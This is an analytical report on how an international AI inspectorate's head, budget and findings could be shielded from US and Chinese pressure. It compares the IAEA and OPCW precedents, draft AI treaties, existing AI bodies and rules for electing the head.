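# Protecting the head and findings of an international AI inspectorate from United States and Chinese pressure

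## What independence means for an AI inspectorate, and how powerful states can undermine it

An international inspectorate checks whether states keep an agreement and reports what it finds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for civilian nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for chemical weapons. No such body exists for AI. Researchers have proposed several, mostly to police limits on the largest AI systems. Any of them would have to report on the United States and China, which lead the field. These two states would probably pay much of the inspectorate's budget and could hurt it more than any other state could.

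The IAEA and the OPCW have the same basic structure. All member states meet in a conference, normally once a year, with one vote each. A smaller group of member states, the Board, supervises the work between those meetings. The IAEA's Board has 35 members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), and the OPCW's equivalent has 41 (Chemical Weapons Convention, *Article VIII*). The inspectors and other permanent staff form the Secretariat, under a single head called the director-general. Governments hold the seats and votes in the conference and on the Board, but the Secretariat must not take instructions from any of them.

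### What inspectors would check

Most proposals start from computing power. A large training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Chips are therefore easier to count than data or ideas.

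*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, on a register that states update every 90 days. The hardware and training limits support each other. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so they would need about two years to reach the 10^24 ban.

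Inspectors would check training runs, chip stocks and data centres, and in some proposals laboratory work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include visits to AI developers, with interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two jobs across all of these checks: confirming that declared computing was what the operator claimed, and confirming that nobody is doing undeclared computing.

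The nuclear comparison is weak in two ways. First, nuclear material is radioactive and border detectors can pick it up, while AI chips give off nothing comparable, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Satellites may spot a large data centre by its heat, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing, so the inspectorate would depend heavily on access that the inspected state grants. Second, an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector checks whether a banned substance is present. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws this distinction from a study of arms control inspections. A state can dispute a judgement more easily than a measurement, which is a good reason to keep a technical finding (what inspectors measured or observed) separate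 from a verdict that a state broke the agreement.

### The path of one finding

In a hypothetical case, inspectors visit a declared data centre in the United States or China. The operator's logs show finished models answering customers' questions, but the inspectors' power meters show the steady load of a large training run.

Inspectors can record the mismatch only if the state lets them in. Refusing access is the most direct form of interference, and Iran is the clearest recent example. In 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA (RUSI, *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*). A year later, inspectors still could not fully monitor its nuclear programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026). The harm can outlast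 the refusal, because inspectors cannot simply resume a continuous record of a stockpile after a gap. The Jerusalem Post quoted a complaint that the agency had lost the "continuity of knowledge" it needed. Such a gap might harm an AI inspectorate more. The most capable systems take months to train (Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024), so a forbidden training run could start and finish undetected during a year without inspectors.

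A state can also influence who the inspectors are. Under its Statute, the IAEA designates inspectors "after consultation with" the state they will visit, and that state may send its own officials with them. A host state can also revoke inspectors' visas, as the United States did to Russian inspectors in June 2023, after Russia had halted inspections under New START, the two countries' treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

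The inspectors send the meter readings to a technical division. At the IAEA, analysts compare three streams of information: what the state declares, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including open sources and tips from other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes the system's reliability to this cross-checking. A state can try to manipulate each stream. It can hold back the logs, or pass on intelligence about its rival while keeping quiet about itself. It can also place its own nationals in the division, where they may slow an analysis or report on it to their government. Darya Dolzikova, who wrote the RUSI commentary, has pointed to the risk that member states influence the Secretariat's technical work through nationality and funding.

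Recruitment would make this problem worse for AI. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many people able to interpret the meter readings would come from companies in the two inspected countries and might hope to return to those companies.

The finding then goes to the head of the inspectorate. On paper, the head of the IAEA has no choice about passing it on, because inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. There is discretion earlier, in deciding whether a strange power reading is non-compliance or an anomaly that calls for one more visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves more room for delay. Its Secretariat must tell the Executive Council, the OPCW's equivalent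 of the IAEA Board, about doubts it could not resolve in consultation with the state concerned, so a state may be able to postpone the report by keeping the consultation going.

This makes the head the most rewarding target for pressure. A powerful state can try to install a compliant person at the start and later threaten dismissal. The OPCW's members removed José Bustani in 2002, before his term ended, in the case behind the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. Less visibly, a state can oppose the head's reappointment. An OPCW head serves four years and may serve four more, so a head in the first term always has something to lose. A state can also put pressure on the whole organisation by withholding its assessed contribution, the share of the budget it is legally bound to pay. Or it can target the head personally. When the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, offered to visit the bombed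 sites in 2025, Iran's foreign minister called the offer possibly "malign in intent". Iran could do little to him beyond criticising him and denying access. The United States or China could add financial sanctions, travel bans and criminal charges.

At the Board, governments can ask for more study, soften a text or vote it down. The Iranian case shows how much the Board's verdict can differ from the Secretariat's finding, even when both concern the same facts. The Secretariat's 2025 report listed discrepancies in nuclear material and described some Iranian conduct as contrary to the country's obligations, but it did not declare non-compliance. The Board did so in a divided vote on a resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that this was the first such verdict on Iran in nearly two decades.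 Iran then attacked both the analysis and the vote as political. RUSI's commentary grants that the complaint has some merit for the vote but finds it unconvincing for the analysis, which repeated concerns that earlier heads of the agency had also documented.

Whether all members hear of a problem depends on the rules. The IAEA's Board must report non-compliance to every member and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. For the OPCW's Executive Council, informing all members is only one of several measures it may choose. Neither organization's rules require anyone to tell the public, and both protect confidential information, which gives an embarrassed state an argument for silence. Other members may prefer silence too. A state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another state it suspects, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that governments have historically not used this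 right when the suspect had a great power behind it. In the invented case, the suspect is itself a great power.

A state can leave at any point, or hint that it will. The IAEA's Statute lets a member withdraw by written notice, owing only its share of the current year's budget. The IAEA could survive most individual departures, but an AI agreement might not survive the loss of either the United States or China, because each accepts limits largely on condition that the other does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

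### A definition, and three invented heads

An inspectorate is independent of a state when that state cannot change the content or timing of a finding, whether by instructing the people who make it, by controlling their jobs, pay or safety, or by controlling the evidence and money they need. One test is whether the report could come out differently if the facts stayed the same but the state wanted the opposite result. If it could, the inspectorate is not independent of that state. No inspectorate passes this test completely, because any government can deny inspectors entry. Inspectorates differ in how much a state loses by interfering and whether others can see it.

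Existing treaties promise only limited independence. Both the IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid the head and staff to take outside instructions, and forbid member states to try to influence them. Yet the Statute also places the director-general "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". An order from a single government therefore breaks the rule, but the same order may not break it if a majority of the Board has adopted it.

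*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard to AI companies, asking whether their outside checkers are neither paid by them nor answerable to them. An intergovernmental body cannot meet that standard, because the states it inspects also fund and govern it. It is more useful to ask whether any one of those states, or the two largest together, can decide what a finding contains.

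The head of an inspectorate can be independent without being impartial, which would require applying the same standard to every state. For example, a head who has distrusted China for a whole career might interpret every ambiguous meter reading against it. Even so, a head with secure tenure, secure funding and complete data would be independent by the definition if neither Beijing's wishes nor Washington's affected the reports. Secure tenure would not correct the head's bias and might prolong it.

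A head whom a Board majority can dismiss at any time without giving reasons is not independent, even after years of fair and honest reporting, because the definition depends on what a state could do, not on what it has done so far. When such a head reports nothing wrong in an American data centre, outsiders cannot tell whether there was nothing to report or the head was afraid to report it.

Finally, a head could have a guaranteed term and funding under an agreement that lets each power choose which logs inspectors see. The inspectors would report honestly, but their finding at every important site would be "could not determine". If the state wanted openness, the same facts would lead to a different finding. Protecting the head's job is therefore not enough to make the inspectorate independent.

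Neutrality, which is distinct from independence, means not taking sides in a political dispute. Grossi practised it when he declined to blame Russia for safety violations at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which exasperated Ukraine. That restraint can allow inspectors to stay at a contested site, but an inspectorate that finds a violation has to publish a finding that helps one side.

Independence also does not guarantee that an inspectorate's findings will be correct or that states will heed them. The IAEA failed to detect the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, which was a failure of competence and access. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, resisted US pressure and reported no evidence of a revived programme, but the United States invaded anyway.

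People most often confuse independence with freedom from accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish having to explain a decision from real accountability, in which a bad explanation can have consequences. A head can face both and still meet the definition of independence, so long as the consequences follow from proven faults and not from an unwelcome finding. For example, auditors can check the accounts, experts can re-examine the measurements, and a tribunal can hear evidence of misconduct.

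### One power, opposed powers, joint pressure

How well a protection works depends on who is applying the pressure. Sometimes only one power does. For example, the United States might want the inspectorate to suppress meter readings from an American data centre, while China decides that the matter is not worth a dispute. The head of the inspectorate then needs either support from other member states or rules that work without that support.

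Opposed pressure arises when the two powers want contrary results. The IAEA has long faced a version of this. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former agency official, describes how Western states focus on what Iran withholds while Russia and China stress what it provides. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) also places China on Iran's side. Opposed pressure makes the head's job harder but also offers some protection, because each camp has a motive to stop the other from capturing the office. The danger is paralysis, with each camp blocking the other's candidates and reports. A subtler danger is that the head may create a false balance by pairing every finding against one power with a finding against its rival, regardless of what the meters showed.

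Joint pressure means that the United States and China press for the same result, whether or not they coordinate. For example, both might be secretly training military AI models above the limit. Each would like the other to be exposed, but may prefer that neither is. Or both might want a finding against a third country whose laboratories are catching up. In either case, any safeguard that relies on one power to block the other stops working. This can happen even when relations are generally terrible, because it depends on what the two governments want from a particular finding.

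### The case for some state control

Removing all state control over the inspectorate would also be dangerous, even if its head had good intentions, because the head would answer to nobody and could see inside every major AI laboratory. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate's staff could examine all the code and data behind any training run above 10^22 FLOP, under supervision and without carrying storage devices out. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

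States may also refuse to join, and an inspectorate that neither the United States nor China joins would inspect nothing important, however independent it was. The United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about proprietary information, and that treaty still has no inspectorate. For AI, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as invasive, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that an auditor every side trusts may be hard to find.

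These arguments strongly support controlling how the inspectorate handles secrets, by vetting its staff, logging who opens which file, and punishing leaks. They give much weaker support to letting a government decide whether the power readings go into a report. A state that may redact secrets can remove the finding along with them. Confidential computing, in which hardware runs code that both sides have reviewed and releases only the result, would leave less to redact, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every state-level attack. Somebody would still have to decide what to redact, and if the inspected state decides alone, the inspectorate is not independent of it.

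## How much independence current AI proposals would give

Proposals for checking an AI agreement range from having the United States and China inspect each other to creating a separate organisation to inspect both. They usually describe the inspections in detail but say little about who would be in charge. The main exception is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft has a full article on governance.

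### Each power inspects the other

The simplest proposal needs no international body. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests "whole-lab inspection", in which Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading American AI companies and American inspectors inside the Chinese ones. The inspectors could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question employees and examine hardware. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think governments could arrange this quickly because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments.

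This access would let inspectors enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised. To find hidden projects, the two governments would get production and sales records from the chip makers and compare them with the computing power at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity data would provide an extra check.

Whole-lab inspection is a form of party-on-party inspection, in which the treaty partners' own officials do the checking. It has no international head to appoint or dismiss and no common budget to withhold. The Chinese government could refuse an American inspector entry or hide evidence, but only the American government could edit the inspector's report or dismiss the inspector's boss. An American government that wanted to preserve the agreement might conceal a Chinese violation, and one that wanted to leave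 it might exaggerate the significance of an ambiguous log. Other countries would have two national accounts and no neutral one to compare them with.

Rivals have inspected each other in this way before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. They watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. The comparison with AI is weak, though, because a missile is easier to recognise than a forbidden experiment among thousands of permitted ones.

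Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that neither country would show its rival its most valuable code by arguing that the secrets already leak through employees who change jobs, published research, hacking and spying. This is plausible for general ideas, but a government that puts up with some theft may still refuse to hand over everything. If either power refused access or later withdrew it, Choussat and Khoja would fall back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. Those measures might slow that country down, but no one could use them to check whether it was keeping the agreement.

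### A technical body under a two-member council

The MIRI draft adds a shared organisation but leaves the two powers in control of it. Under Article III, the states that join form a "coalition" with two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body corresponds roughly to the Secretariat of the IAEA or the OPCW. The coalition has no conference of all members, so a state outside the Council has no vote. The Council may invite selected states to join its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they still have no vote.

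The Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the director-general, oversees the technical body and approves challenge inspections. All its "proactive" decisions require consensus, so both members must agree. Applied literally, this rule would let either power block a challenge inspection of its own sites.

Each Council member can also veto decisions by the technical body. Article III does not define "decision". The word clearly covers a new limit on computing power, but it is less clear whether it covers a technical finding, such as a suspicious power reading from an American data centre. If it does, the United States could veto a finding about itself, and the technical body would not be independent of the United States. A sentence exempting technical findings from the veto would fix this problem while still letting the two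 powers veto changes to the rules.

The director-general serves for four years and can serve a second term. The Council can "recall" the director-general, and Article III lists no grounds and provides no hearing. Recall and reappointment are presumably both proactive decisions, which need the consent of both powers. Neither power could then dismiss the head alone, but either could block a second term, so a head who wanted one would have to stay acceptable to both. Article III also lacks the ban on outside instructions that protects the staff of the IAEA and the OPCW.

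Within these limits, the director-general would have some real power. The director-general can create or disband divisions of the technical body, which starts with seven, including ones for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. When delay would be dangerous, the director-general can immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Article III leaves open whether one member could use its general veto during those thirty days. This emergency power covers the agreement's rules and gives no similar protection to a finding that the United States or China broke them.

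The United States and China would do some of the inspecting themselves, alongside the technical body. Under Article IV, any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both countries' inspectors, who must be physically present at the site. A French company in a member state would therefore need permission from both American and Chinese officials, while France would have no vote on the Council. The technical body would also give both powers information about declared training runs to support their own checks. In these respects the draft is more like whole-lab inspection with a shared office than like the IAEA.

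Only Council members would pay assessed contributions to the regular budget, on a scale the Council sets. At first there would be two payers, and either could block the budget. Ordinary members would save money, but they would have no established share to increase if one of the two stopped paying.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this structure. The first is that no agreement could work without both the United States and China, so its decision-making should reflect their power. The distribution of computing power supports this argument. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a UN panel found the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

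Another reason is that limits on computing can be changed faster when fewer states must agree. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a system of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve, so a limit that is safe when governments sign the treaty could soon be too high.

The third reason is distrust. Each power would run its own verification alongside the other's, and its intelligence agencies could continue their work. The technical body would perform only the functions that must be centralized. Scher and colleagues think this would give both powers the assurance they need while reducing their autonomy the least. They also allow for more Council members, such as states with particular leverage over AI development, and present the whole text as an illustration that negotiators would revise.

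These are good reasons for requiring both powers to consent to the treaty and to major changes in it, but much weaker reasons for giving either power a veto over a measurement. The argument about speed even counts against the consensus rule, since two rivals may take longer to agree than a larger body takes to vote. The thirty-day emergency power partly solves this problem, but only for rule changes.

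Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the IAEA's Board, which they call the Board of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is loose because no single member can block a decision of the IAEA's Board. Their other precedents, the INF Treaty and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, fit the draft better because they left verification to the parties.

### A body led by the United States

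OpenAI has suggested something closer to an international agency but has provided few details. On May 13, 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he suggested that the body could resemble the IAEA and that governments could build it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, with AI safety institutes in other countries. His reported remarks did not cover the choice of a head, voting or funding.

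These suggestions fit together poorly. IAEA inspectors work for the agency, which no member state formally leads, while the staff of a national institute work for their government. If the American institute tested an American model, the finding would come from employees of the Commerce Department, whose superiors could influence it in the ordinary course of their jobs. A central office could compare results from several institutes, but it would need its own access to the models to know whether a national institute had left something out.

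The American institute also depends on the companies' consent. Tanner and colleagues report that it has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. A network built on these arrangements would start with no right to enter a company without its consent, even in the country leading the network.

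It is unclear whether either government would want such a body. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and China would have little reason to accept inspections by an organisation led by its main rival. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since it would be one of the first companies the body examined.

### An organisation modelled on the OPCW

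Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a separate inspectorate, based partly on data from past treaties. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by who carries out the inspections: the treaty partners, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation. In treaties between two states, the partners inspected each other in 95% of cases and organisations carried out the inspections in 4.9%. In treaties among more than two states, organisations carried them out in 47.4% of cases.

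If these percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, they can only mean that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties were party-on-party and 18 of the 38 in multilateral treaties were institutional. The difference is large, but it does not fully support the paper's conclusion that institutional inspectors for a multilateral AI treaty have "strong historical precedent". Even in multilateral treaties, institutions carried out slightly fewer than half of the mechanisms. A few organisations may also account for many of the 18, because one treaty can contain several mechanisms. And the figures show how often states chose each type of inspector, but not which type caught more violations or resisted more pressure.

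How an AI treaty is inspected would also depend on who makes it. If the United States and China made a deal alone, the usual practice would be for them to inspect each other. If a hundred states joined as equals, they would be more likely to set up an institution to do it. The MIRI draft fits neither case well, because any state can join but only two govern it.

The practical argument for an institution is stronger than the statistical one. One secretariat could replace hundreds of mutual inspections that would be very hard to coordinate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments would find the institution's reports harder to dismiss as political. Iran still dismissed the IAEA's analysis as political, but it would have had an easier case against a report written by American officials.

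The data also suggest that an inspectorate would be good at remote monitoring, such as with cameras and seals that send data continuously. Institutional inspectors used it at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors. This would suit AI, where a training run may start and finish between visits. But only bilateral treaties protected states' own surveillance. They contained all ten clauses against interfering with satellites and similar systems, and all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that an AI treaty also leave such surveillance unobstructed. This could help an inspectorate's independence, because a head who suppressed a finding would risk being contradicted by a government that had observed the same site with its own surveillance.

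The proposed organisation would copy the OPCW's model, especially its work with industry. Its main source of information would be a monitoring network like the one that detects nuclear tests, with data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would routinely visit top-tier facilities and follow up anomalies elsewhere. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

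Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not discuss how the organisation would choose its head, take votes or raise money. Copying the OPCW in full would give the United States and China two of the 41 seats on the Executive Council, a much weaker position than under the MIRI draft. It would also bring in the rules under which the OPCW's members removed José Bustani. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do warn against one OPCW rule, a seven-year limit on staff employment, which they say drives experienced people away. Such a limit would also give AI inspectors more reason to seek jobs at the companies they inspect.

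### The organisations that already exist

Governments have created two international AI bodies with broad membership, and neither is an inspectorate. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 and hosts it in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no Western country (The Decoder, *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*). Iran, Vietnam and several others signed on July 31 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*,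 2026), making China the first country to do so.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Its voting rules give this description some support. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that all members meet in a Council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, or 20 of the 29 members, and if all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds.) This rule gives China no veto, whereas the MIRI draft would give it several.

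However, the WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin with three members, two of which would make a quorum. China would then have far more weight than it would among 38 members.

The agreement has few rules on leadership. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. Magliveras describes no procedure for choosing or removing the head of the Secretariat, who would be the most important appointment in an inspectorate.

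WAICO's member states pay annual contributions on a scale derived from that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which sorts its members into ten classes and an extra one for the poorest. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from outside governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organisation's aims. These rules would be risky for an inspectorate, which could end up taking donations from the companies it inspects, though they might be adequate for a body that runs training programmes.

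WAICO currently has no such role. Its functions cover only civilian AI and include building poorer countries' capacity, matching suppliers of AI with users, and coordinating technical standards. Many governments seem to want this kind of help more than inspections. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

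The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regional groups. The General Assembly resolution that created it allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

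This vote shows that states can appoint an expert body over a great power's objection when no state has a veto. But the panel imposes much less on the United States than an inspectorate would, because it assesses existing research and has no right to enter a data centre. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft of the panel's mandate, also limited it to non-military AI, so a secret military training run would fall outside its work.

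The panel's first report offers a precedent for separating technical findings from verdicts. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. But the panel's remit lasts only three years, and an inspectorate that needed a new mandate so often would have to worry about offending the states that could refuse one.

### Talks between the two powers

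The United States and China have discussed AI several times in 2026 without agreeing to inspections. Before the May summit, American officials said they would explore a regular channel for talking about AI (Claims Journal). After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

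The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

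A dialogue and an incident channel would help the two governments warn each other of accidents, but neither would give anyone the right to check what the other side reports. Each power has meanwhile built groups without the other. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. At least one state, Kazakhstan, has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO.

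### Who would control the head, the money and the findings

The table compares the four proposals for checking an AI agreement. "Silent" means the proposal gives no rule. The last row lists the OPCW's rules because the Uppsala proposal is modelled on that organisation, although it does not specify which of these rules it would keep.

| Proposal | Who appoints the head | Who removes the head | Who pays | Who publishes findings |
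|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | No head | No head | Silent | Silent |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, by consensus | The same two states; no grounds listed | The same two states, on a scale they set | Article III is silent; under Article IV, both powers receive information on declared training runs |
| OpenAI's idea | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Uppsala proposal | Silent (OPCW: the conference of all members, on the Executive Council's recommendation) | Silent (OPCW: its members removed a head in 2002) | Silent (OPCW: all members, through assessed contributions) | Silent (OPCW: no duty to inform the public) |

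## Voting rules for choosing the head

The rule for choosing the head determines who can block a candidate and who can install one. A state that can only block may keep out a head it distrusts, or keep the post empty. The power to install a head is more dangerous, because a state that has it may never need to interfere with a finding afterwards.

This comparison of the rules uses a hypothetical Board of 35 members, the same size as the IAEA's, on which every member votes. The United States and China each have nine allies that always vote with them, which makes two blocs of ten votes and leaves 15 unaligned members. Real alliances are looser, but the example shows what each rule would allow if the blocs always voted together.

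### Six rules on the same Board

Under consensus, a candidate wins if no member formally objects. Any of the 35 members can therefore block an appointment alone, and the United States and China cannot appoint anyone over a third state's objection. The MIRI draft uses consensus on a two-member Council, so no third state could object.

If only named states have a veto, no other state can block an appointment alone. If the United States and China were the named states, a smaller state could no longer hold up an appointment by itself, but the two states with the most to fear from an honest head still could.

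A simple majority is 18 votes. Neither bloc of ten can install or block a head on its own, so this rule protects well against pressure from one power. But the two blocs together have 20 votes and could install anyone they chose, even if all 15 unaligned members voted against.

A two-thirds majority is 24 votes, so 12 votes can block a candidate. Each bloc has 10 votes and cannot block a candidate alone. Together the blocs can block any candidate, but to elect one they also need the votes of four of the 15 unaligned members.

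Some organisations give their members unequal votes. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mainly on its financial share. An AI inspectorate could weight votes by computing power, but the UN panel estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. On those figures, the United States could choose the head alone, even under a two-thirds rule. Milder weights can also have large effects. If the United States and China had seven votes each and everyone else had one, 32 of the 47 votes would be needed to win and 16 to block. Each bloc would have 16 votes, so either could block alone, and together they could install a head without any unaligned support. If the two countries had six votes each, neither bloc could block alone, but together they could still install a head. With five votes each, they could do neither.

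A double majority requires a majority in each of two separately counted groups. The Board might require two-thirds of all members and also a majority of the 33 members other than the United States and China. The second count would give the other members no extra protection, because 18 of those 33 are allies of the two powers and 17 votes are enough for a majority. Counting only the 15 unaligned members would help, because the blocs would then need eight of them, rather than four, to install a head. The treaty would have to list the unaligned states, though, and some, such as Kazakhstan with its ties to both camps, would be hard to place.

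| Rule | Needed to win | Can one bloc block? | Can both blocs together block? | Can both blocs together install a head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Yes | Yes | Only if no other member objects |
| Two-thirds, with a veto for each power | 24 of 35 and no veto | Yes | Yes | With 4 unaligned votes |
| Simple majority | 18 of 35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-thirds | 24 of 35 | No | Yes | With 4 unaligned votes |
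| Weighted two-thirds, 7 votes per power | 32 of 47 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Double majority, counting the 33 others | 24 of 35 and 17 of 33 | No | Yes | With 4 unaligned votes |
| Double majority, counting the 15 unaligned | 24 of 35 and 8 of 15 | No | Yes | With 8 unaligned votes |

The two blocs can block a candidate under every rule in the table. A higher threshold or a second count makes it harder to install a bad head but easier to obstruct an appointment. With 20 of the 35 votes, the blocs can defeat anyone who needs a majority to win. Preventing this requires either that some allies vote differently from their bloc or that the treaty allow an appointment without a vote in the candidate's favour.

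### How the nuclear and chemical inspectorates choose

Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the Board appoints the director-general for four years with the approval of the conference of all members. The Board's choice requires a two-thirds majority under the *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, which the Board can amend or suspend by a two-thirds vote. The same rules require a secret ballot and leave abstentions out of the count.

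Whether abstentions count as votes can matter as much as the threshold. In the 35-seat example, ten opponents cannot block a candidate whom the other 25 members support. But if six of those 25 abstain and only the remaining 29 votes count, the 19 in favour fall one short of two-thirds. A power that could not win six states over might still persuade them to abstain. Abstentions can also help the two powers install a head. If five unaligned members abstain, the blocs' 20 votes are exactly two-thirds of the remaining 30.

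A single abstention decided the IAEA's 2009 leadership contest. In March, Yukiya Amano of Japan beat Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa by 23 votes to 12, one vote too few to win the post, according to World Nuclear News' *Start again in Vienna* (2009). The Board called for new candidates. In July it held six polls in one day, according to World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009). In the last poll, Amano again received 23 votes, with 11 against, but this was now enough because one member abstained. The United States and like-minded countries had backed Amano, while developing countries had backed Minty, according to China Daily's *IAEA chooses Japan's Amano as new chief* (2009). A dozen states had thus delayed an American-backed candidate for more than three months.

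Something similar happened ten years later. Rafael Grossi of Argentina had early support from the United States and Brazil, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog picks Argentina's Grossi as next chief*. Yet in one October ballot he trailed Cornel Feruta of Romania by 16 votes to 17 (IAEA, 2019). He led the next ballot by 20 to 14, still short of the two-thirds he needed, and then won with 24 votes (Webb and Kimball, 2019, *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA*).

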